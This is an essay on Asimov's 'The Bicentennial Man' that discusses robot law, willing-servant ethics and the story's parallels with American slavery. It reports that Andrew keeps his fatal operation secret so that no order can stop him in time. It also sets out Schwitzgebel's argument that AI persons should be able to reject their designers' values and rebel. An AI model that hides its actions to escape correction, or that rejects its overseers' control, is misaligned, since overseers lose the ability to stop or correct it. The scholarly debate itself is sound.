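He could also have waited, since a later legislature might have been friendlier. Paul had once warned Smythe-Robertson that Andrew would live for centuries and could keep up a legal battle forever. But Andrew thinks waiting would be useless, because people can bear to die only as long as everyone else dies too, and so will never accept an immortal human being. This is a guess about human psychology, and he calls the operation a gamble.

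Andrew's next words to Li-hsing are the strongest evidence against the idea that he is dying to save his aspirations. He says the operation will be worth it if it wins him recognition, and also if it doesn't, because it will then "bring an end to striving". Someone trying to save his aspirations would hardly be consoled by the thought of their ending. Andrew sounds tired, and the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect its own existence, should stop a tired robot from killing itself.

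If Andrew is interpreting the Laws rather than evading them, he should keep to a reading even when it goes against him. With Smythe-Robertson, he decides that only physical harm counts. But he tells Li-hsing that losing one's aspirations is a worse death than losing one's body. If that is true of a robot, it is presumably true of people, and then the First Law should protect their hopes and feelings as well as their bodies. Li-hsing weeps when he tells her he is going to die. By the standard he applies to himself, he ought at least to have asked whether her grief counted as harm.

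Each reading gives Andrew what he wants at the time, which suggests evasion, although the two arguments are about a century apart and he is entitled to change his mind. He does not evade the Laws easily, however. He can't finish the sentence when he first hints at the operation to Li-hsing ("If I could bring myself"), and at the surgeon's he puts off the decision by asking sad questions. The Third Law is most likely still holding him back.

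Asimov seems to have thought that Andrew stayed within the Laws. In his introduction to this story and "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him", he says that he adheres strictly to the Three Laws. In the other story, U.S. Robots builds robots that can judge whose orders deserve obedience, and two of them eventually decide that they are the human beings who best qualify. Asimov calls that story "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story". Andrew's reinterpretation of the Third Law is just as bold, but easier to sympathize with because he is the one who dies.

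### Why he kept it secret

Andrew did not tell Li-hsing or his lawyers about the operation beforehand because he was "sure I would be stopped". They might have stopped him by argument or by going to court, and a man planning his own death would hide it from his friends for the same reasons. But they could also have stopped Andrew with an order, and he would have had less to fear from telling them if he had been able to refuse one.

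As soon as Li-hsing learns of the operation, she seizes Andrew's arm and says, "Change it back." This is a much plainer command than Magdescu's advice, and Andrew doesn't claim that he may ignore it. He says, "It can't be done", because the operation has done too much damage. By keeping quiet until it was over, he made sure that any order against it would come too late. The Second Law doesn't seem to have weakened here; nobody knew enough to order him to stop while he could still have obeyed.

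### Could he have done otherwise?

Anderson holds that a being is morally responsible for an action only if it intended the action and could, in some sense, have done otherwise. She admits that both are hard to establish for a machine. If Andrew had followed principles only because somebody programmed him to, like the story's later, more predictable robots, people would not be inclined to hold him responsible. But he finds "creative ways" to follow the Laws, and she thinks this convinces readers that he meant what he did and could have acted differently. Her example is his choice to let his body die.

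She is right about the difference between Andrew and the later robots. Paul complains that his receptionist, a newer robot, needs guidance at every point once anything unconventional happens. Andrew can work out for himself what a Law requires in a situation his makers never imagined, and he can explain why.

The Laws still bind Andrew after he reinterprets them, just as a lease still binds a tenant who finds a reading of it that lets her keep a piano. He needs to be ingenious only because he can't break the Laws. His ingenuity shows that they left him more options than anyone had thought, but not that he could have chosen an option he believed they forbade.

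Anderson's example is also awkward for her argument. Andrew says that letting his body live would have violated the Third Law. If he believes this, the Law required the operation and, by his own account, he had no choice. If he doesn't, he may have had a choice, but he was making an excuse for breaking the Law, so the example no longer shows him following it creatively.

She could reply with a point from one of her notes, that philosophers analyse "could have done otherwise" in different ways, some of them compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. On one such analysis, Andrew could have done otherwise if he would have acted differently had he wanted something else. He probably would have. If he had cared less about being a man, he would not have thought of losing that hope as a death, and the Third Law would have kept him away from the surgeon.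 So the choice depended on his own values, even though the Law required him to act on them. This may make him responsible for the choice, but it doesn't give him the power to refuse an order.

### After the declaration

The World President declares Andrew a man about a year after the operation. No one says that this releases him from the Laws, and no one alters his brain again. If the Laws are built into his brain's pathways, it is not obvious how signing a declaration could affect them.

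The declaration could have made a difference if it led Andrew to conclude that he was no longer a robot, since the Laws tell a robot what to do. He had already found new readings of "harm" and "existence", and in his last moments he thinks of himself as a man. The surgeon's case shows that a positronic brain can drop an objection when somebody tells it that the patient is a robot, but that concerned the patient's status rather than its own. The two robots in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" do turn the Laws in their own favour by deciding that they are human beings. Asimov never shows Andrew reasoning this way, and Andrew had relied on being a robot to get the operation.

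Andrew is already so weak that he attends the ceremony in a wheelchair. Nobody gives him an order there or on his deathbed, so the story never shows whether he would still have to obey.

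## Robots built not to want freedom

Andrew tells Li-hsing that legislators need not fear setting a precedent by declaring him human. He says he is the only free robot and the only one of his type, "and there will never be another", and that U.S. Robots can confirm this. He can be sure because the company stopped making robots like him well over a century earlier and has since moved steadily further from them.

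### What the company changed

The first change, from generalized pathways to more precise ones, came before Andrew asked for his freedom. Sir called the new robots worthless and was certain that Mansky had dropped the old design because, after a good look at Andrew, he disliked the unpredictability. The company's later president, Smythe-Robertson, confirmed the change without giving that reason. When Paul complained about his robot receptionist, Smythe-Robertson replied that Paul would be much more displeased if it improvised.

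The company also switched to leasing its robots and recalling them early. Paul remarked sarcastically that no robot it currently made was useful after its twentieth year. Andrew says that the company "extorted" customers' consent to the replacement, and nobody sought the robot's consent. Asimov does not suggest that Andrew was the reason for the leases, and the company could have withdrawn old robots simply to supply newer models.

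Early recall still leaves a robot less time to come to want freedom, and Andrew was slow to show any sign of wanting it. When Feingold asked the young Andrew what he planned to do with his money, Andrew said he would pay for things that Sir would otherwise have to buy. That answer would have made him seem a contented servant.

The last change came after Andrew received his android body, when U.S. Robots began to build gigantic positronic brains, each controlling between a dozen and a thousand brainless robots by microwave. The company claims that this is more efficient, but Paul suspects a backlash against Andrew, since the "brain will have no body to wish changed" and the robots will be unable to wish for anything. By the time Andrew brings Magdescu his combustion chamber, perhaps thirty percent of the robots on Earth still have their own brains, and Magdescu expects that the robots that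 stay on Earth will soon have none.

Paul tells Andrew that his artistry led the company to make robots more precise and specialized, that his insistence on an android body brought about the separation of brain and body, and that his freedom established the principle of robot rights. Paul thus attributes the changes in robot design to Andrew's art and his new body, not to his freedom. U.S. Robots had stopped making robots like Andrew before any court heard his case, apparently because it disliked surprises, so the story doesn't quite show a company redesigning its robots to get around a court ruling. The company did have a motive to do so later. Paul says that it fought the campaign for robot rights because people may not want to buy a robot that has them.

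The central brains may protect the company less well than Paul thinks. The freedom ruling covers "any object" with a suitable mind, and a gigantic positronic brain could well have one. It would have no body to want changed, but it could still want to be free. If it won its case, its owner would lose control of up to a thousand robots at once. Andrew worries instead that the company will end up with a single brain controlling several billion bodies, which he calls dangerous and "not proper at all."

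### A surgeon who enjoys obeying

Andrew orders a robot surgeon to operate on him. It is one of the few robots that still have their own brains, because a surgeon needs one, but its mind is so limited that it doesn't recognize Andrew, the most famous robot in the world. When Andrew asks whether it has ever thought it would like to be a man, it hesitates, as though the question fitted nowhere in its pathways, and answers that it is a robot. He asks whether it would be better to be a man, and it says it would be better to be a better surgeon, which it could become only by being a more advanced robot. When he asks whether it is offended that he can order it about, it says that unless an order conflicts with the First Law, "obedience is my pleasure."

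This might be mere politeness, as when a waiter says "my pleasure," but the surgeon shows no sign in the conversation of wanting anything else. Andrew doesn't ask it about freedom, so it isn't clear whether it understands the idea. That hardly matters under the ruling, because the judge required a mind that both grasps freedom and desires it. A surgeon that understood freedom but didn't want it would still have no claim.

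A manufacturer can therefore keep its robots from being freed, without defying any judge or making them stupid, by leaving out the desire for freedom. It could build a robot with all of Andrew's talent that discusses freedom sensibly and then says it would rather be told what to do. An owner who kept such a robot for ever would not be denying it anything it wanted.

Tooley's account of rights protects a captive whose captors have conditioned him to want slavery, but it doesn't obviously protect the robot surgeon. The captive would want his freedom if his captors had left him alone. U.S. Robots did not suppress an earlier wish in the surgeon, because the surgeon didn't exist before the company built it. The company could have designed the brain so that the robot wanted freedom, but by Paul's reasoning about brains, that would have been a different robot.

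If the company has done wrong, then, it did so when it designed the surgeon. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over whether it is wrong to create a willing servant, a being designed to want to serve. Few of them have had Asimov in mind. Only one of the works discussed most fully below refers to his Laws, in a note that doesn't mention Andrew, so the comparisons with his robots here are not the philosophers' own.

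### Petersen's defence and a complaint about the maker

Steve Petersen defended the creation of such servants in papers from 2007 and 2011. As Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) summarize his argument in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, he thinks there is nothing wrong with making them if they take joy in their work and their desires are strong and coherent enough to survive good reflective reasoning. The first condition should satisfy a utilitarian, who cares about pleasure and suffering. The second should satisfy someone who cares about rational choice, because a servant who thinks carefully about its life and still prefers to serve seems to have chosen it. Petersen compares such a servant to a human employee who enjoys washing dishes.

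A robot that is content only because it cannot think about its situation does not meet Petersen's second condition. Asimov's surgeon falters at the first question about being a man and gives no sign that its contentment would survive reflection. Petersen's argument fits much better with a cleverer surgeon that had seriously considered other lives and still wanted to operate on people.

Bartek Chomanski objected in 2019 that creating servile beings displays the vice of manipulativeness, according to the short account in Schwitzgebel (2025), *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*. The objection assumes that manipulativeness is a vice and that designing a being to want what suits the designer is manipulative. Because it concerns the maker's character, it can succeed even if the servant is no worse off. The second assumption is open to doubt, however, because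 manipulation normally steers people away from wishes they already have, and a robot that has not been built yet has none.

### Bales on a happy servant's autonomy

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) asks whether creating willing servants wrongs the servants themselves, and he chooses a case that avoids the usual objections. His imaginary servants are about as intelligent as people and want nothing unrelated to their service. Serving makes them happy and never requires them to do anything immoral. They could leave at any time, and because they have wanted to serve since they came into existence, nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. He argues that their makers would still impair their autonomy, by which he broadly means their capacity to govern themselves.

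Bales starts from two assumptions that he admits are controversial. The first is that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relations with other people, as the case of slavery suggests. The second is that it also depends partly on how she came to have her desires. He supports the second with a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a graduate student, is industrious and Beth is not, until their dean hypnotizes Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. The two women now have much the same motives, but only Ann seems autonomous, and the only possible explanation is their different histories.

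Bales finds two faults in willing servitude. The first is that all the servant's desires derive from somebody else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, and her deference seems to show a lack of self-respect. The servant is more servile than she is, since even the most servile human has some desires of her own. The second fault is that somebody gave the servant its desires because they suited somebody else. Bales thinks this treats the servant as a tool, even if the desires themselves are harmless. He concludes that there are strong moral reasons against making willing servants, though other reasons might outweigh them.

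The story of Beth supports Bales less than it seems to, because much of what is disturbing about it is that the dean's hypnosis took away the life she already had. Bales's servants never had another life. A supporter of Petersen can agree that the dean wronged Beth and still hold that a being is autonomous if its desires survive its own reflection, whoever put them there. To answer this, Bales has to rely on the claim that designing a mind entirely for one's own convenience is disrespectful in itself. Many readers will agree, but the claim is close to the conclusion he is arguing for.

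Asimov's surgeon resembles Bales's servants but differs in two ways. It probably could not leave the operating room if a human ordered it to stay, which makes its position worse than theirs. But its mind is narrower, and Bales allows that respect may require less for less sophisticated beings. He makes this point about labradors, which Petersen had used as a counterexample because people have bred them to enjoy retrieving. Bales also points out that a labrador wants many things no human asked for, and often wants to keep fetching long after its owner has had enough, whereas the surgeon expresses only one ambition, to be better at surgery.

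### Designing for self-respect

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss "human-grade AI", artificial beings who deserve as much moral consideration as ordinary humans. They expect people to be tempted to build such beings as cheerful, even suicidal, servants. In one of their examples, from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a talking cow introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is eager to be eaten. Another example is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile.

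Schwitzgebel and Garza think the cow fails to see that its life is worth more than somebody's dinner, and they blame its designers. They propose that human-grade AI "should be designed with an appropriate appreciation of its own value". Their argument assumes that the cow is the diners' moral equal and that it is wrong to build an equal who cannot see this. Petersen could accept both premises and say that a happy dishwasher knows its own worth. Bales himself notes that the argument is limited because it concentrates on servants who would die for trifles, and not every servant would.

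Schwitzgebel and Garza have a further argument about Robo-Jeeves that doesn't depend on sacrifice. If his owner, Wooster, irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must have the same irrational preferences, because he wants whatever Wooster wants. If Wooster dies, Robo-Jeeves must reorganize all his desires, whereas Wooster's desires would stay mostly the same if he lost Robo-Jeeves. Schwitzgebel and Garza doubt that anyone so dependent can think seriously for himself about what to value.

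Their hardest case is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to plunge into the Sun for science, which it does with ecstatic pleasure. The mission is worthwhile, and Sun Probe isn't subordinate to anybody's whims. They compare it with Second Probe, who grows up with robot parents, goes to robot school, considers other ways of living and eventually chooses the same mission for the same reasons. They think Second Probe chooses more freely. They therefore also propose that an AI able to reflect on its values should have enough time and experience to explore them and perhaps change them.

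By chance, Andrew had a brain his makers had left unusually open, a library, years of conversation with Little Miss, and an owner who refused to send him back. The surgeon presumably had none of these. A law requiring makers to provide them would do more to produce robots like Andrew than the freedom ruling could, although Andrew's long education never gave him the chance to reconsider obedience itself.

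Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that AI with this kind of freedom would be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wise never to build it. They also recommend that designers avoid making anything whose moral standing is unclear, and instead build either a being with full standing and the freedom that goes with it, or something so different that nobody need worry much about it. By this advice, the brainless robots are among the most defensible things that U.S. Robots makes, whatever the company's motives. The surgeon is harder to defend. It can converse, has preferences, and says that it feels pleasure, so its maker cannot be confident about its moral standing either way.

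### Klara and the right to rebel

In his later paper, Schwitzgebel goes beyond servants to discuss safety and alignment, two of the main aims of AI safety research. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. His main example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). She is an "Artificial Friend" to a disabled girl, Josie, and would gladly die to make Josie's life even modestly better. At the end, she looks back contentedly on her years of service from a junkyard. Her existence makes nobody in the novel unhappy and makes several people happier. Schwitzgebel still calls her creation "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity", because her makers gave her the intelligence to value herself as an equal but not the emotional capacity to do so.

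His argument has two premises:

1. Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.

It follows that no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned. Schwitzgebel also offers a version in which both premises are about the inclination to rebel instead of the capacity, since one might object that Klara could rebel in some sense but never would.

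The second premise rests on the value of self-respect, which he defends in several ways. He asks readers to imagine a being first without a sense of its own worth and then with one, and to agree that the change improves the world. He also argues that it would be odd if people ought to respect everyone except themselves. He concedes that these arguments are unlikely to persuade a classical utilitarian, who would see much pleasure and very little suffering in a world full of delighted servants.

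Schwitzgebel answers Petersen's comparison of robots with employees by describing Cam, a sixty-year-old who has cleaned the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since graduating in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. His life is not servile, and a robot could choose one like it. But that robot would be neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's terms, because it would quit if its working conditions became bad and would not give up its motorcycle just because someone else wanted it.

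Much of Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his definition of "safe". By that definition hardly any decent human adult is safe, since most people will act against somebody's interests to protect their own. If the word meant only that an AI could be relied on not to attack people without provocation, a robot could be safe and still respect itself. Schwitzgebel accepts that his first premise requires fairly strong definitions. His argument therefore counts against total deference, but is much weaker against ordinary limits on violence.

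Asimov's Laws are about as strong as such definitions get, and Schwitzgebel calls them, in a note, a famous fictional example of this approach to safety. He says that a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but would be making a mistake if he died to save the child's left hand. A robot under the Three Laws would have to make that mistake, because losing a hand is an injury and the First Law overrides the Third. His argument is therefore an objection to the First Law as well as the Second. By that argument, Andrew's makers would have wronged him both by making him lie down for the two men on the road and by leaving him unable to fight them off. Nobody in the story, including Andrew, asks for a change that radical.

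### Can a maker wrong someone who doesn't exist yet?

A defender of U.S. Robots could argue that the surgeon has lost nothing. If the company had not built it to enjoy obeying, the surgeon would not exist, because the company would have built some other robot or none at all. And the surgeon seems to like its life.

Bales replies that an action can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. If a man changes his wife's order in a restaurant while she is out of the room, he has done something wrong even if the new dish suits her just as well. Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This is surely wrong, even if the child would be better off as a slave than not existing. Schwitzgebel adds the example of parents who agree to have a child only on condition that they will painlessly kill it at age nine.

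These cases refute the idea that an action is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. They don't settle the case of the surgeon, though, because the wife had ordered something else, and the children will presumably want their freedom or their lives, while the willing servant never wants anything that its maker withholds. Schwitzgebel offers a closer parallel from another Ishiguro novel, *Never Let Me Go* (2005), about children whom society raises to be killed for their organs, some of whom become reconciled to it. But people may condemn that society because the children die young, whether or not the children accept their fate. To condemn the making of a servant who lives long and happily, one has to believe that autonomy is good for a person even if she would never miss it. Bales believes this, but Petersen's defenders don't have to, and probably no example could show that they must.

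### Hunger, warmth and the wish to obey

Another reply is that human beings didn't choose their basic desires either, such as those for food and warmth, and these are as hard to give up as the surgeon's wish to please. Bales answers that an outside cause does not threaten autonomy merely because it is outside. The laws of physics helped to make us, but they are not agents and cannot treat anyone with disrespect. Human beings also have many other desires, which they can examine and give up, while a mere servant has only desires connected with its service.

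This is a good answer for Bales's extreme case, but it suggests an easy way for a manufacturer to avoid the objection. U.S. Robots could give the surgeon a love of chess and some opinions about music that it could revise, and leave its pleasure in obedience untouched. Bales accepts that makers could ensure that AIs serve humans to some extent without impairing their autonomy, but he doesn't say how much of a life of its own a servant would need. His argument about disrespect might still apply to the desire to obey, since the company would have installed it for its customers' benefit. But parents sometimes have a child partly because they want help on the farm, and few people would say that this means the child isn't autonomous. How much of the child's life the parents mean to take up seems to matter, which makes the objection to willing servants a matter of degree.

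### Safety as a reason for limits

The most practical defence of obedient robots is that disobedient ones might be dangerous. Schwitzgebel would allow an exception for extreme danger, in which people could build a safe and aligned superintelligence with humanlike moral standing if all of humanity were at risk and nothing else could save it.

Other recent work treats the conflict as a problem to manage. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) warns that the obvious solution, not creating AI systems that merit moral consideration, may be unrealistic, and suggests other ways to reduce the risk of mistreating them. Adrià Moret's *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour or training them with rewards (reinforcement learning) could harm them. Moret finds only a partial tension between AI welfare and safety. Robert Long, Jeff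 Sebo and Toni Sims reach a similar view in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They think the tension is moderately strong, and that people should look first for measures that serve both aims.

In Asimov's world, safety justifies the First Law far better than the Second, which mostly requires service. A robot that could never injure anybody would be safe to live with even if it refused to cook. People might reasonably want a robot to obey an order to stop when it is about to do damage, but that hardly justifies making it obey an order to stand on its head.

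The surgeon's enjoyment of obeying also doesn't make it safer, since it would obey just as reliably if it hated every order. The best defence of its pleasure is that it spares the surgeon misery. If a robot must obey anyway, it seems kinder to build one that likes obeying than one that spends its life wishing for something else, as Andrew did. Bales suggests in a note that the happiness might be a further harm, because it is the wrong emotion to feel about one's own subjection. That is hard to accept from the surgeon's point of view. But the company deserves little credit for this kindness, because it also built the Second Law into every robot.

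Even if Bales is right, his argument would not free the surgeon. He limits his question to whether people should create willing servants and leaves aside how they should treat those who already exist. A legislature could forbid U.S. Robots to make more surgeons like this one, but freeing this one would not give it anything it wants. The only wish it expresses to Andrew is to be a more advanced robot. If that requires a new brain, then on Paul's view this surgeon would cease to exist and the hospital would get a better one.

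## The parallel with American slavery, in the story and its adaptations

In the story Asimov wrote for the American bicentennial, the servant Andrew tells his owner, "I wish to buy my freedom." Many readers have seen Andrew as representing the people Americans enslaved. The comparison fits the purchase, the court case and the attack on the road well, but it fits the Second Law much less well.

### What Asimov wrote and what he said about it

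Anderson thinks the story is clearly meant to remind Americans of their history, in which African Americans especially had to fight for freedom and acceptance. She compares what the two men do to Andrew with the indignities that enslaved people suffered. She supports her reading with Li-hsing's remark to Andrew that "segments of the human population fought for full human rights."

Li-hsing doesn't say which segments she means, and the courtroom scene offers better evidence of the parallel. When Little Miss imagines a law against keeping Andrew in "involuntary servitude", she uses the words of the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865. Andrew then asks the judge whether he would wish to be a slave. He also has his owners' surname, as many enslaved people did. At eighty-three, Little Miss tells George that the money Andrew earned "is the foundation of everything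 we have", much as many slaveholders' descendants inherited wealth that enslaved people had produced.

Asimov's own remarks are less helpful. He told Anderson about the commission, but his wish to avoid writing about 1976 doesn't suggest that he set out to write about American history. None of his remarks that Liptak quotes mentions slavery, and Liptak himself never felt that Asimov drew on it for his robots. To Liptak, they simply exist as workers and family servants in an idyllic post-war America.

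The philosopher Blum (2016), in *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, finds hints to the contrary in other stories. In "Runaround", the makers of early robots built "healthy slave complexes into the damned machines", and the robots say "Yes, Master". Asimov called a story about a proofreading robot "Galley Slave". In "Robot Dreams", published ten years after *The Bicentennial Man*, a robot named Elvex dreams of a man who says "Let my people go!" When Elvex admits that he was the man, Susan Calvin destroys him. Blum is sure that Asimov had the slave spiritual in mind. Asimov, who had written a two-volume guide to the Bible, may equally have been thinking of Exodus, which is also a story about slaves.

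Asimov evidently knew that his robots resembled slaves, and he had been joking about it since the 1940s, but that doesn't show that he planned Andrew's life as a history of Black Americans. Blum also doubts that reading, and asks whether it would mean that Africans in America were free at last after two centuries, but dead. An allegory needn't match its subject everywhere, but Anderson can't easily treat Andrew's death as a detail, because it is what finally wins people over.

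### Paying for oneself

Dynamic Subspace's *Bicentennial Man*, an essay by Jason Ellis on the story and the 1999 film, finds a closer model in the autobiographies of former slaves, naming those of Olaudah Equiano, Frederick Douglass and Booker T. Washington. Equiano's, from 1789, includes a scene very like Andrew's request for freedom. Robert King, his owner in Montserrat, had promised to free him for forty pounds. When Equiano brought the money, King protested that he would never have made the promise if he had expected him to earn it so soon, and a ship's captain had to persuade him to free Equiano. Little Miss has to do the same with Sir, who, like King, had thought of himself as generous and disliked being taken at his word.

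In the United States, an enslaved person generally couldn't make a binding contract, so buying freedom depended on the owner's honesty. Moses Grandy, an enslaved boatman in North Carolina, describes in his 1843 narrative paying six hundred dollars to each of two successive owners, neither of whom freed him. He gained his freedom only after a man he trusted bought him and let him repay the price. Andrew's savings depended on his owner in the same way, but his owner was more honest.

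People could also lose their freedom after buying it. A Virginia law of 1806 required newly freed people to leave the state within a year or risk being enslaved again. Free Black people carried papers to prove their status, because a white man could claim them as runaways. Ellis compares their situation with Andrew's on the road, where one of the men he meets suggests that a robot without an owner could be theirs.

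The comparison fits that remark, but freedom papers would not have helped Andrew. They protected free people from those who doubted or denied their freedom. Andrew's attackers know he is free and choose him partly for that reason.

Blum adds that the freedom ruling would have overthrown the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, under which federal officials returned people who had escaped slavery. He is surely right, since anyone who ran away understood freedom and wanted it. The Act also barred alleged fugitives from testifying at their hearings, so they could not have won their cases as Andrew did, by what he told the judge.

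### Freedom with duties attached

Under Roman law, a freed slave could still owe service to his former owner. A slave formally freed by a Roman citizen usually became a citizen himself and took his former owner's family name. He still owed respect to that owner, now his patron, and needed a magistrate's permission to sue him. Often he had also sworn to work for the patron for a certain number of days.

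Andrew seems to be in a similar position after the ruling. He has the Martins' name, he lives in a house they provided until he has paid for it, and Little Miss has told the court that he would go on serving them. But a Roman freedman owed his duties to one patron, and Roman jurists held that the patron could demand only services that involved neither disgrace nor danger to life. Andrew has to obey everybody, with no such limits on what they can order. The two men on the road order him to undress and plan to have him take himself apart, which would have violated the Roman limits on both disgrace and danger.

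The Black Codes are closer to Andrew's case in some ways. Southern legislatures passed these laws in 1865 and 1866, largely to keep freed people working for white employers. Mississippi required freed people to have written proof of a home or a job each January. Those who left a job before the contract ended lost their wages for the year, and anyone could arrest them, return them to the employer and collect a reward. Few American laws have come closer to giving people the power that every stranger has over Andrew. South Carolina called Black workers under contract "servants" and their employers "masters". It also made Black craftsmen buy a yearly licence to work for themselves. Andrew is luckier in this respect, since he can make furniture for anyone who commissions it.

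Congress answered the Codes with the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gave Black citizens the same right as white ones to make contracts, sue and give evidence. White Southerners kept coercing Black people for generations with debt, prison labour and violence, and white juries seldom convicted the attackers. Paul meets the same obstacle with the law against humiliating robots. The parallel is very strong here, because both Andrew and the freed people had legal rights that their neighbours wouldn't uphold.

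### What slave codes could not do

Blum compares the Three Laws with the slave laws, which kept slavery working by confining slaves to their place. But slave codes provided for patrols, passes and whippings because legislators knew that people would run away and refuse orders, while Asimov's robots need no patrols. Slaveholders liked to say that Black people were naturally suited to serve, but their laws show that they didn't rely on it. In Asimov's world, U.S. Robots makes robots that really are suited to serve. Slaveholders could only wish for the kind of loyalty Little Miss describes when she says that Andrew can't help being loyal because "it's built in".

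This makes Andrew an awkward stand-in for an enslaved person. A reader who takes the allegory too literally might conclude that enslaved people were obedient by nature, which is false and which Asimov gives no sign of believing. The story at least makes clear that Andrew's makers built his obedience into him.

The blog post *the bicentennial man by isaac asimov* (2014) also finds that the slavery metaphor fails because of the Laws. It points out that a human told to strip would protest and tremble, or else fight or run. Andrew reacts somewhat similarly, hesitating before he undresses and later quivering on the ground, but he is unable to refuse.

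In his autobiography, Equiano describes how two white men stopped him near Savannah after he had bought his freedom and claimed he was a runaway they were looking for. He told them to keep off, because he had seen such tricks before, and added that he had a stick with him. They talked for a while and left. Another man might have died for answering like that, but Equiano could judge for himself whether to take the risk. Andrew also meets two men on a road who think they can make him theirs, but the Second Law requires him to obey people, so he lies down where they tell him to.

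Enslaved people usually obeyed because refusing could mean a beating, sale or death. When the danger lessened, they could stop, and during the Civil War hundreds of thousands left their owners and headed for Union lines. Andrew's obedience doesn't depend on threats, so it wouldn't end if they disappeared.

Even "involuntary servitude," the phrase Little Miss used in court, would not cover Andrew's obedience under the Second Law if it were read as American judges read it now. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Supreme Court held that involuntary servitude, in federal criminal law, means forcing someone to work by physical force, by legal coercion or by threatening either. A stranger who tells Andrew to stand on his head uses none of these, because the Second Law makes Andrew obey a spoken order.

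Blum argues more ambitiously that both robots and slaves are impossible. A master wants a servant who can notice and overcome problems while carrying out an order, but a servant who can do that already has the kind of agency that the master denies him. This explains well what was incoherent in the slaveholder's view of the people he owned. But Blum also calls slavery "logically impossible", which is much too strong, since slavery existed for thousands of years.

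### One free robot

The two cases also differ in scale. In 1860 the United States had nearly four million enslaved people and almost half a million free Black people. The Thirteenth Amendment freed everyone who was still enslaved, after a war in which about 180,000 Black soldiers had served in the Union army. The freedom ruling in the story frees one robot, though its wording could cover others. Millions of other robots remain privately owned, and no one in the story brings a second case.

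Andrew also has help from a legislator's family and its law firm. An enslaved person with a sympathetic owner might have had some of this help, but nobody could have freed four million people that way.

Andrew shows some concern for other robots. He helps with the harmful-orders law, and he writes what he calls "a history of robots, by a robot" to explain how they feel about their life on Earth. The words "by a robot" serve much the same purpose as "written by himself" on the title pages of Equiano's and Douglass's autobiographies. But unlike Douglass, who used his fame to demand that slavery end for everybody, Andrew never asks for another robot's freedom. He even uses his uniqueness to reassure Li-hsing.

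### The price of acceptance

Sue Short, in *The Measure of a Man* (2003), compares Andrew with the android Data from *Star Trek*, and Blum quotes her description of Andrew as "in effect born a slave". Ellis also finds the civil rights allegory strong, and much better in the novelette than in the film. He cites Thomas Jefferson's claim in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that Black people were dull in imagination, and that he had never seen in them even "an elementary trait of painting or sculpture". Andrew answers such prejudice by carving. But Ellis adds that Andrew's successes oversimplify the difficulties people of colour have faced, and still face, in gaining civil rights and acceptance.

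Andrew's art is part of that oversimplification. If a carving proves that its maker deserves freedom, a robot that can only sweep floors has no way to prove that it does. The judge's rule avoids this mistake, but Andrew would hardly have reached a court without the money from his carving. Ellis is also too generous when he says that Andrew transcends both his status as property and the restrictions of the Three Laws. The court ended his status as property, but he was still obeying strangers decades later.

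A harsher criticism is that the story rewards assimilation. Andrew puts on clothes, exchanges his metal body for one that looks human, learns to eat, and finally arranges to die. People accept him only when he hardly differs from them. Chang (2024), in *Perceiving the Human through the Nonhuman*, points out that Andrew gives up many benefits of being an immortal machine to become human. Chang reads the story more as a re-examination of what is authentically human than as a story about the changing status of robots.

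In Asimov's story, Magdescu makes the same objection. He calls becoming a man "a puny ambition" and tells Andrew, "You're better than a man." Andrew doesn't answer him. Asimov doesn't quite endorse Andrew's having to die to be recognized as a man either, since Li-hsing blames the legislators' "emotional antipathies" and calls Andrew a fool for accepting death. But the story ends with Andrew gratefully shaking the World President's hand, and nobody apologizes to him.

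Critics of assimilation could also point out that Black Americans had to fight for recognition of what they already were, while Andrew has to change himself first. Abolitionists in Britain and America circulated the picture of a kneeling slave with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" to make people admit that he was. But even Andrew's own lawyer tells him that he is not a human being, however much he may resemble one.

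### *The Positronic Man*

The 1992 novel keeps the novelette's outline. According to Liptak, Asimov died in April 1992 without seeing Silverberg's expansion, so anything the novel adds about slavery is weak evidence of what Asimov meant in 1976.

In *The Positronic Man*, Andrew again wins his legal freedom, according to the Publishers Weekly review. The novel names the judge, Harold Kramer, and the opposing attorney, James Van Buren, according to the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes. The opponents now include the Regional Labor Federation, which fears that people will lose work if robots gain recognition. It sides with U.S. Robots, although it has always opposed the spread of robots. This makes the opposition more realistic than in the novelette, where the attorney has only his assumption about human beings. Slavery had defenders who profited from it, and some white workers opposed emancipation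 because they feared competition.

The novel also keeps the attack, according to the film blog Musings of Middle-Aged Geek. *"Bicentennial Man" (1999) gives Isaac Asimov's story a pop-friendly makeover* mentions street punks who force Andrew to take off his clothes. So the novel keeps both the ruling and Andrew's obedience after it.

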